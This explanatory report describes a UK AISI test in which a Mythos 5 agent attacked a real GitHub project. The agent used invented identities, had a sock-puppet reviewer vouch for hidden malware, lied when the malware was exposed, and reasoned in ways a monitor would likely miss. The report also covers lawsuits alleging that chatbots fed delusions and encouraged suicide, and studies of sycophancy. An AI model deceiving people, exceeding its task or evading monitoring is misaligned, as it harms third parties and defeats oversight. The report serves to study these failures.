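| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
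| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of these actions did not involve deceiving anybody. Those that did came mainly from a single Mythos 5 agent, which spent about a day and a half on the attempt.

After failing to get into the simulated network, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It wrote a change to the project that looked like a repair but contained hidden malicious code. The change would take effect only if the project's maintainer, the person who looks after the code, approved it. By approving it, the maintainer would have unknowingly helped the agent spread code that could have harmed people who later installed the program. Hinton's argument about systems with goals predicts this situation, since an honest request for approval would have failed.

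The agent looked up the project's two maintainers and emailed both under invented names. It also created a second GitHub account and used it to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the change. Meanwhile, a member of the public grew suspicious, ran the code in a sealed-off environment and warned on the project's page that it was malware.

The agent denied this. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* recounts that it altered its earlier submission to look harmless and claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident. It then waited a few minutes before posting a supportive comment from its second account so that, according to a summary of its reasoning, the comment would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also used the first account to publicly thank the second for its independent check, and considered starting again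 under a new identity.

The maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with.

Fake reviews, false names and a feigned apology take little psychological subtlety, and they are familiar to anyone who has sold things online. The agent's persistence is more notable, because it answered each setback with another lie over many hours.

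The people involved coped well, but they had unusually good defences. The code was public and anyone could test it, and programmers who accept contributions from strangers expect some to be malicious. A bystander raised the alarm, which could not happen in a private scam that only the victim sees. Even so, AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on whether somebody was paying attention.

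Copies of a model can carry a plan from one run to the next by leaving notes, which bears on the objection that chatbots cannot share a long-term plan because each conversation starts from scratch. In one case, agents in separate runs found one another through GitHub. One left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed them. These agents had the same task, so their cooperation is not evidence that they shared any aim beyond it.

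### Unusual conditions

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access to measure the most they could do. The public cannot use the models in this configuration. AISI had also not told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told. OpenAI, however, says that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved uses of the internet that the prompt forbade, according to Henrys in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*.

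In some runs, mistakes in the task instructions also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed without going beyond the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and less acceptable methods, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The numbers are too small to give a useful rate. If only one of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved sustained deception of real people, the true rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 12%. The rate under ordinary conditions could be much lower, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

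### Did the agent take the people for real?

Hacking exercises often include invented characters, and deceiving one is no worse than bluffing in a computer game. In its written reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned at one point that it was probably using the real GitHub, but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In August AISI described the evidence as mixed.

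Its researchers investigated further and reported the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When the record of an agent's work on a long task grows too long, software routinely replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from the moment before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it directly about the maintainer.

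With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 pieces added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays. This supports AISI's view that the missing instruction contributed to the incident, although continuing in three of 25 replays would be a high failure rate for an agent with access to real people.

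The researchers also listed 15 bad reasons that Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was invented. In 83% of its answers the model cited the maintainer's public mention of using AI tools, which is common among programmers. In 17% it argued that no genuine exercise would allow an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. All of the model's bad reasons pointed this way, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. They suspect that training has favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but say they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

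The one-sidedness also has a more innocent explanation. Almost everyone an agent meets in a hacking exercise is invented, so a model that starts from that assumption will misread ambiguous clues in the same direction each time. But this doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on in replays where the summary led it, when asked in a separate run, to answer that a real person would be hurt. This differs from a person knowingly doing wrong, because nothing made the model consider that answer when it decided to continue.

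Five other recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same gap between answers and behaviour to a lesser degree, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The gap depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

Anthropic's own replays support the same conclusion. In runs replayed from one moment in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

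### How far the behaviour extends

To see whether the incident was a fluke, AISI's researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and an outsider the agent might attack instead. They ran eight models through each challenge two to five times. They recorded steps toward the worst outcome, an attempt to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and these steps included creating a false identity and influencing a human reviewer.

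| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
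| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is only limited reassurance, since a more capable version might get past the obstacles. The three newest Anthropic models in the table did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or just better at spotting a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

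Suspecting that a situation is staged can therefore make a model behave better or worse. A model that suspects it is being tested tends to behave better. In the 2025 blackmail simulations, Claude Opus 4 made its threat in 55% of the runs it judged to be real and only about 7% of those it judged to be tests. But a model that treats the people it is dealing with as fictional may deceive them more readily, and the July incident shows that this can happen when the people are real.

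This second kind of mistake can also happen outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its traffic from OpenAI employees. They recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated.

An agent that has reasoned its way to an innocent description of what it is doing is also harder to supervise. AI companies use other programs to monitor agents' reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and this agent's reasoning shows few of them. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic told the press its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately. But Anthropic's own analysis of one of its earlier incidents found that a monitor that checked records afterwards would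 probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

### "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"

Several critics thought that AISI had little reason to be surprised. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with the filters off and no restrictions on internet access, and he was more struck by the missing restrictions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*), "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She compared the episode to the shortcuts that machine-learning systems have always found, which meet the letter of a goal but violate its intention. She also worried that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it.

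Mitchell is right that the agent had no agenda of its own. AISI also said the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. The analogy with hacking on request fits the lies less well. Human security testers do sometimes trick people, but only people whose employer has agreed to it, and AISI had asked the agent to attack a simulated network, not to deceive anyone. Semafor pointed out that Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Removing a filter against hacking does not remove that rule, so the safety training meant to enforce it failed under pressure.

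Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organization Apollo Research, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same facts. He told Scientific American that AI companies stand to lose billions if their agents behave like this, and "they still can't" train the behaviour away. Several developers have now reported agents attacking outside systems during tests, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation. But the July incident differed from the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic ones because its main method was deceiving people, which AISI had never seen before. The evidence therefore supports Hobbhahn's argument more strongly for unauthorized hacking than for manipulation.

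According to Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the incidents' common failure was that nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The lack of monitoring explains why the agent could keep going for so long, but not why it started lying.

Some commentators suspected developers of staging the recent incidents to advertise how powerful their products were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of this incident, because a government body discovered it and used part of its report to describe its own mistakes.

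Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's abilities and dangers, disagreed with the sceptics, saying that Mythos 5 had deceived people "with apparent awareness" that its target was real. The October experiments give him some support, since the model could usually work out that the maintainer was real once it had the evidence. They do not establish what happened in July, when it had less evidence and nobody asked it.

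AISI has given the records to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. METR's review was still pending when AISI published its follow-up study on 23 October. Anthropic commissioned a separate METR investigation, which covers Anthropic's own testing incidents, not this one.

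## Court cases and reports of people who acted after talking to a chatbot

Unlike the programmers whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, who could run its code and warn each other, most of the people in the following cases talked to a chatbot alone, often for weeks. Several of them died. The public knows about these conversations largely from lawsuits that their families brought.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what they intend to prove. Its contents are allegations until a court hears evidence, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote.

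### The allegations in Gavalas v. Google

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, five months after his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide. He brought claims for wrongful death and product liability, the body of law that makes companies pay for harm from defective goods (O'Brien, 2026).

According to the complaint, Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. Within weeks he believed that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had to free it from captivity. When he asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response" (Chow, 2026, *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*).

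Gemini then allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was working for a foreign power. When he sent it a photograph of a car's number plate, it pretended to look the plate up and told him that the agents had followed him home.

The complaint also describes a series of missions to get Gemini a body. On 29 September, Gavalas drove for about an hour and a half to a cargo hub near Miami International Airport, carrying knives and tactical gear. Gemini had told him that a truck there would be carrying a humanoid robot from a British flight. He was to stage an accident and ensure the "complete destruction of the transport vehicle and… witnesses". No truck came. According to Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, Gavalas reported this to Gemini, which replied that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him and called off the mission, and he drove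 home.

On 1 October Gemini allegedly sent him to fetch a medical mannequin from a storage facility in the same area and gave him a door code, which did not work. It then told him that they could now be together only if he died and joined it in a digital world. He wrote more than once that he was afraid, and worried about what his death would do to his family. Gemini reassured him, started a countdown and suggested farewell letters that would hide the real reason. He died at home on 2 October.

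Gavalas hurt nobody else. His father's lawyers say the only thing that prevented an attack "was that no truck appeared", according to Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes the trip more cautiously, as scouting a possible violent mission. It is uncertain whether the lawyers are right, because Gavalas never faced a real driver and some people who go to a place intending violence turn back.

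No truck came because Gemini had made it up. But the address was real, and the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says finding a real building there made Gavalas more certain of the rest of the story. If a system that could look up actual deliveries had told him the same story, it might have led him to a real truck.

### What the transcripts add

Joel Gavalas found the chat logs, which fill about 2,000 printed pages, on his son's computer about two weeks after the death. The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts, and its report, carried by To Vima, supports several of the allegations. In the transcripts, Gemini sets the countdown and discusses keeping the truth from the family.

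Joel Gavalas's lawyers allege that Google designed Gemini to "never break character", but the Journal also found that Gemini reminded Gavalas on several occasions that it was a language model taking part in a fictional role play. At times it tried to end the conversation, and in the last conversation it directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times. But the role play resumed after the reminders, and earlier on the day he died Gemini had been urging him on.

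These reminders help Google less than they might seem to. A warning is useful if the reader believes it more than what comes next, and Gavalas believed that powerful people were holding Gemini captive. Someone who believed that could easily take a sudden statement that "I am a language model" as the captors speaking. Gemini had also given him two contradictory accounts, and he had no way to tell from the conversation which to trust.

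The Journal attributes the visit to the cargo hub to what Gavalas told Gemini, so the visit is less well supported than the messages themselves. He may well have gone, but a witness or camera footage would be stronger evidence.

Public records show that Gavalas was already under strain. Chow found that police had arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence against his wife, who had asked for a divorce. He pleaded not guilty. In September prosecutors agreed to drop the case if he stayed away from her and from weapons and kept out of further trouble. Ten days before the airport trip, police cited him for driving on a long-expired licence, which broke the agreement. His father told the Journal that his son had no known mental health problems.

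According to Stephen N R in *My Love, My King*, the Journal counted more than 4,700 messages in his Gemini chats over two months, or almost 80 a day. For part of that time he talked aloud to Gemini Live, a voice feature that responds to the emotion in a user's voice. He told it "You're way too real" when he first tried it.

### Google's defence

Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect", and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company also called the exchanges fantasy role-playing, according to Wallman in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*.

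The complaint alleges that Gavalas's messages about violence and self-harm set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, and that nobody restricted his account or stepped in. Google says that Gemini gave him a hotline number. These accounts could both be true. If so, the dispute is about whether a company whose systems detected signs of a crisis dozens of times has done enough if its chatbot gives the user a hotline number and continues the story.

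In court, Google has relied mostly on legal arguments. It asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that the father's claims are about what Gemini wrote and not about its design, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google says judges have refused to apply product liability to words and ideas, partly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also told the court, Beck reports, that Gemini once tried to end a conversation for Gavalas's safety, and he replied that it had misunderstood him.

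In its July reply brief, Google went further and argued that nobody can sue over a "hazard" that consists of words exchanged with a general-purpose AI, or over editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to answer, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

Joel Gavalas's lawyers reply, in effect, that Google made the product behave this way. "This was not a malfunction," they write in the complaint, arguing that Google wanted users to become emotionally dependent so that they would keep talking. The transcripts cannot prove what Google wanted, but internal documents might. Plaintiffs usually get those documents only if the court denies the motion to dismiss.

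That July brief is the latest reported step in the case, and the judge had not ruled when Beck wrote. A judge deciding this kind of motion assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy. So even a ruling for the father would not settle whether Gemini did what he alleges.

Google has since worked with clinicians to redesign Gemini's "Help is available" feature, which appears when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

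### Speech or product?

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar. She also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive that output.

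Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She accepted that the app could count as a product, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). Google remained a defendant because of its alleged part in developing the service.

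Garcia's side has described the ruling as broader than it was. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents her, says the outputs are not protected speech because they lack the human intention that expression requires. Conway only declined, early in the case, to hold that they were speech. The question never reached a trial because Google and Character.AI settled this and several similar suits in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). No appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and the judge in the Gavalas case doesn't have to follow it.

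OpenAI is raising the same First Amendment defence in a case about violence. Florida prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then 20, with the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two men. He had reportedly told ChatGPT that he was lonely, depressed and a victim of bullying. The widow of one of the men alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

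The free-speech defence is partly reasonable. Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable when a reader or listener imitates what they published, since otherwise few people would dare to publish anything dark. There is less reason to protect a private conversation with a chatbot than a novel, because a novelist doesn't know that a reader is suicidal and can't answer when the reader says they are frightened. Gavalas told Gemini that he was frightened, and Google's own systems had flagged his messages.

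Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". These suits may be easier to win than the families' suits, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public does not normally have to prove that a particular conversation caused a death.

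The newest suit against Google involves a child who survived. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that parents from North Carolina sued in California on 4 November 2026 over their 13-year-old daughter's conversations on her school laptop. They allege that the girl, called Emma in the complaint, discussed suicidal thoughts with Gemini for months before the school told them. Their lawyers' summary, *Emma v. Google* (EdTech Law Center, 2026), adds that Gemini told her she had severe psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

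Emma did not attempt suicide. She had asked the chatbot how to stop her "addiction" to talking with AI, according to Common Dreams' *Should Terrify All of Us*. Google replied that its AI search features have the same hotline protections as ordinary search. One of the parents' claims is under a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026, so the Gavalas family could not have used it for events in 2025.

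### Windsor, Greenwich, California, New Jersey

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police that he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had set up on the app Replika. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." It also called his plan wise and told him he could do it.

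Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. Chail had the plan before he began talking to Sarai. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he had already applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. The judge found that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became psychotic.

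In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted hours of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he called Bobby. The Online News Association credits the Wall Street Journal's coverage of the case with documenting the first known killing linked to an AI chatbot.

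Soelberg suspected that people were plotting against him. When he wrote that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT told him it believed him. It also agreed that a restaurant receipt contained hidden symbols referring to his mother. Police reports of his troubled behaviour went back years. In the conversations he made public, neither he nor ChatGPT discussed killing his mother. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025, and alleges that OpenAI has withheld the rest of the conversations.

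Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide, offered to help with a farewell note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family would notice. Chow reports that OpenAI denied liability and said Raine had "misused" the chatbot. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had been having suicidal thoughts for years.

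The parents' lawyer, Edelson, who also represents Joel Gavalas, calls this blaming the victim. It is also a poor defence because a 16-year-old in despair who gets round a safeguard is the sort of user the safeguard is for. The point about earlier suicidal thoughts is much stronger, because it bears on whether ChatGPT caused the death.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, had struggled to think clearly since a stroke. On Facebook Messenger he began flirting with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, gave him an address in New York and invited him over. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train. He fell, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Reuters, which read the messages, reported the case in August 2025. The chat had a label at the top identifying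 the messages as AI-generated. Meta declined to explain why it let its chatbots claim to be real people.

### Who raised the harmful idea first

| Person | Who raised the idea | What the chatbot did | Circumstances beforehand | Who was hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalas | Gemini, by the father's account | Invented missions and urged suicide (alleged, partly confirmed by transcripts) | Separation, criminal charge, no known mental illness | Himself |
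| Chail | Chail | Approved when he asked | Loneliness, then psychosis | Nobody physically |
| Soelberg | Soelberg suspected his mother; the published chats do not mention killing | Agreed with his suspicions | Long history of instability | His mother and himself |
| Raine | Disputed | Answered questions and discouraged disclosure (alleged), and urged him to seek help | Suicidal thoughts for years, according to OpenAI | Himself |
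| Wongbandue | The chatbot invited him | Claimed to be a real woman | Stroke and confusion | Himself, by accident |

Chail's case has the best-tested facts, because a criminal court considered psychiatric evidence and the messages. It is also the clearest case of a chatbot going along with an idea the user already had. Sarai's approval may still have mattered, because advice to cheat in the dice experiments seemed to work mainly as an excuse, and someone who has already decided to do something terrible may want one.

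Gavalas v. Google would be different if the father proves his allegation that the place, the truck, the robot and the instruction about witnesses all came from Gemini. Gavalas could not have had those details in mind for years. Google describes the exchanges as role play, which suggests instead that Gavalas helped write the story and Gemini kept continuing it. The Journal reports that the two discussed early on whether AI could be sentient, and that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia. The full logs should show who introduced each element. Both probably introduced some, since over thousands of messages each side builds on what the other has just written.

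The chatbot was the first to suggest that Wongbandue visit, but the invitation would have been harmless if somebody had lived at the address. He was in danger because the chatbot falsely claimed to be human and his condition left him unable to doubt it.

Mythos 5 lied to finish a task, but nobody has shown that obtaining a mannequin served any goal of Gemini's own. It served a goal of the character Gemini was playing, and that is enough to send someone on an errand if they believe the character is real. Marcus's description of language models as "interactive fiction" doesn't cover this case, because Gavalas took the fiction as real and drove to Miami.

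The companies may also have been aiming for engagement. Joel Gavalas's lawyers allege that Google built Gemini to maximize it, and the Raines make a similar complaint about ChatGPT. Sycophancy alone would explain much of what Sarai and Bobby wrote. It explains Gemini's false number-plate search and invented truck less well, because those went beyond agreeing with the user.

The chatbots in these cases don't show much of the skill that Hinton fears, either. Their lines resemble those in pulp thrillers and romance novels, but Gemini had weeks to deliver them.

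In nearly all of the cases, the person was already ill or isolated. That can be a reason to blame the company, though it is often taken as a defence of the chatbot. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them are psychotic, suicidal or confused by a stroke, so a product that is safe only for healthy people is not safe for its users. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Chow that safeguards seem to weaken as conversations grow longer. People in a crisis are among those most likely to talk for a long time. Bogen also pointed out that Google had made Gemini's memory automatic in August 2025, the month Gavalas began using it.

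### What case reports cannot show

Cause is the hardest thing to establish, because a person's distress may have led them to the chatbot or resulted from using it. Gavalas turned to Gemini while his marriage was ending. If he had confided in other people instead, he might have recovered, or he might have ended up on a forum full of people who also believed that agents were following them.

Without Gemini, Gavalas is very unlikely to have driven to that cargo hub on that day to look for a robot, because according to his father, all of those details came from Gemini. It is much less certain whether he would have become delusional in some other way or died by suicide at another time. In Chail's case, the evidence suggests that he might well have gone to Windsor anyway. Civil claims can succeed despite some of this uncertainty, since a plaintiff generally has to show only that the product was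 more likely than not a substantial cause, even if there were others.

Chat logs make these cases more informative than older arguments about violent films or heavy metal, because investigators can see what the user wrote, what the chatbot replied and in what order. But a complaint contains a few dozen lines chosen from thousands of messages, and if the case settles, the public usually never sees the rest.

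Case reports are even less useful for estimating how often chatbots lead people to harm. A case reaches a court if somebody is badly hurt, a relative finds the chat logs and a lawyer thinks the claim is worth bringing, so harm goes uncounted when the family never sees the logs. Court cases also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of killing themselves, though that surely happens too.

Many people would die by suicide after using a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that around 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year, or 1,200 a week, and some of them would have talked to it about their despair. The fact that somebody used a chatbot before dying is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the chatbot contributed, but the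 content of the messages can be strong evidence.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 630 more people would die each year. That is far more than the number of lawsuits, so much of the harm could go unnoticed. A 1% reduction in risk would prevent about 630 deaths a year, and court cases would not reveal it.

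## What large samples of real conversations show

Lawsuits start with people who came to harm, so they can't show how often chatbots mislead their users. Measuring that requires a sample of ordinary conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold nearly all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published counts from their own records. Outside researchers have to test the products themselves or read what users post in public.

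### How Anthropic sorted 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because one can seldom tell from a transcript whether harm followed.

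To protect privacy, software did the reading. A small model first discarded conversations where the question hardly arises, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". These are the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study:

| What could go wrong | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
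|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user leaves moral questions to Claude as a habit |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

The last two rows mostly measure how much users depend on Claude, not whether Claude did anything wrong. A user who asks for a script before every difficult phone call could get a severe rating even if the scripts were good.

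The severe rates are also less certain than they look. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of the human's, but this test would count a moderate conversation wrongly rated severe as agreement. Moderate cases of distorted belief were about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model had wrongly rated even one in ten moderate cases severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total.

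The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A chatbot used mainly for company would probably have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

The share of people affected can differ a lot from the rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations. If everyone had ten conversations a week and the severe cases fell at random, about 1 user in 130 would have a severe case in any given week. If a few users accounted for most of the cases, the share would be far smaller. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which is closer to the truth, because they examined each conversation separately without following users from one to the next. For the same reason, they could have missed a delusion that grew a little in each of fifty chats.

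### Who leads whom

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and rarely by making things up. Users asked whether they were crazy to think that their relatives or the intelligence services were following them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Most of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation and then asked for another.

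Anthropic concludes that users were not passively manipulated, since they asked for these answers and seldom pushed back. This fits sycophancy better than Hinton's picture of a machine outwitting its listeners. It only partly excuses Claude, because someone who asks "am I crazy?" is asking a real question, and a false answer misinforms them whether or not they were hoping for it.

Sharma and colleagues also measured effects only on users, not on the people who received their messages. In one group of conversations, users courted people with messages that Claude had written word for word. Claude also advised waiting three to four hours before replying and suggested what the summary calls "psychological manipulation tactics". The recipients believed the messages were the users' own words, and they may have been wronged more than the users were.

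### Signs that users acted

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user reporting what they had done or regretting it. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% (about 720) and signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270).

Some users in the first group had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships, moved house or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Most still held the belief. Users in the second group had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is fairly good evidence that the advice was bad for them, at least in their own view.

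The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound, because many people who act on a chatbot's advice never come back to say so. That is a strong argument, but the rates could also be too high. Claude Opus 4.5 made these judgments too, and nobody could check whether a user who wrote "I sent it" had sent anything. The count for beliefs seems to include people who only said they were convinced. As in the court cases, a transcript cannot show what a user would have done without the chatbot.

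Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs that the user had acted on Claude's word were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority or was attached to it. Earlier experiments on obedience and trust suggest the same pattern, but the cause is less clear here, because whatever makes a user ready to act on Claude's word may also lead them to call it "Master."

### What users rewarded

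Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. It stayed above average when users had taken on a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

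A model trained directly on these ratings would therefore learn some of the wrong lessons, as the models trained on simulated users' approval did. Anthropic's training is less direct. The researchers tested one of its preference models (also called reward models) on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment. Picking the answer the model scored highest did not make such behaviour much more or less common. So this part of the training probably wasn't causing the problem, but it wasn't correcting it either.

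Only the rated conversations provide evidence of a trend. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. But only some users rate conversations, and that group may have changed. For example, as models got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people may have complained about ordinary failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the rated conversations.

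### A million people a week

OpenAI counted users instead of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives three estimates for people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
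| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added up. OpenAI said the estimates, which are now more than a year old, might change substantially as its methods improved.

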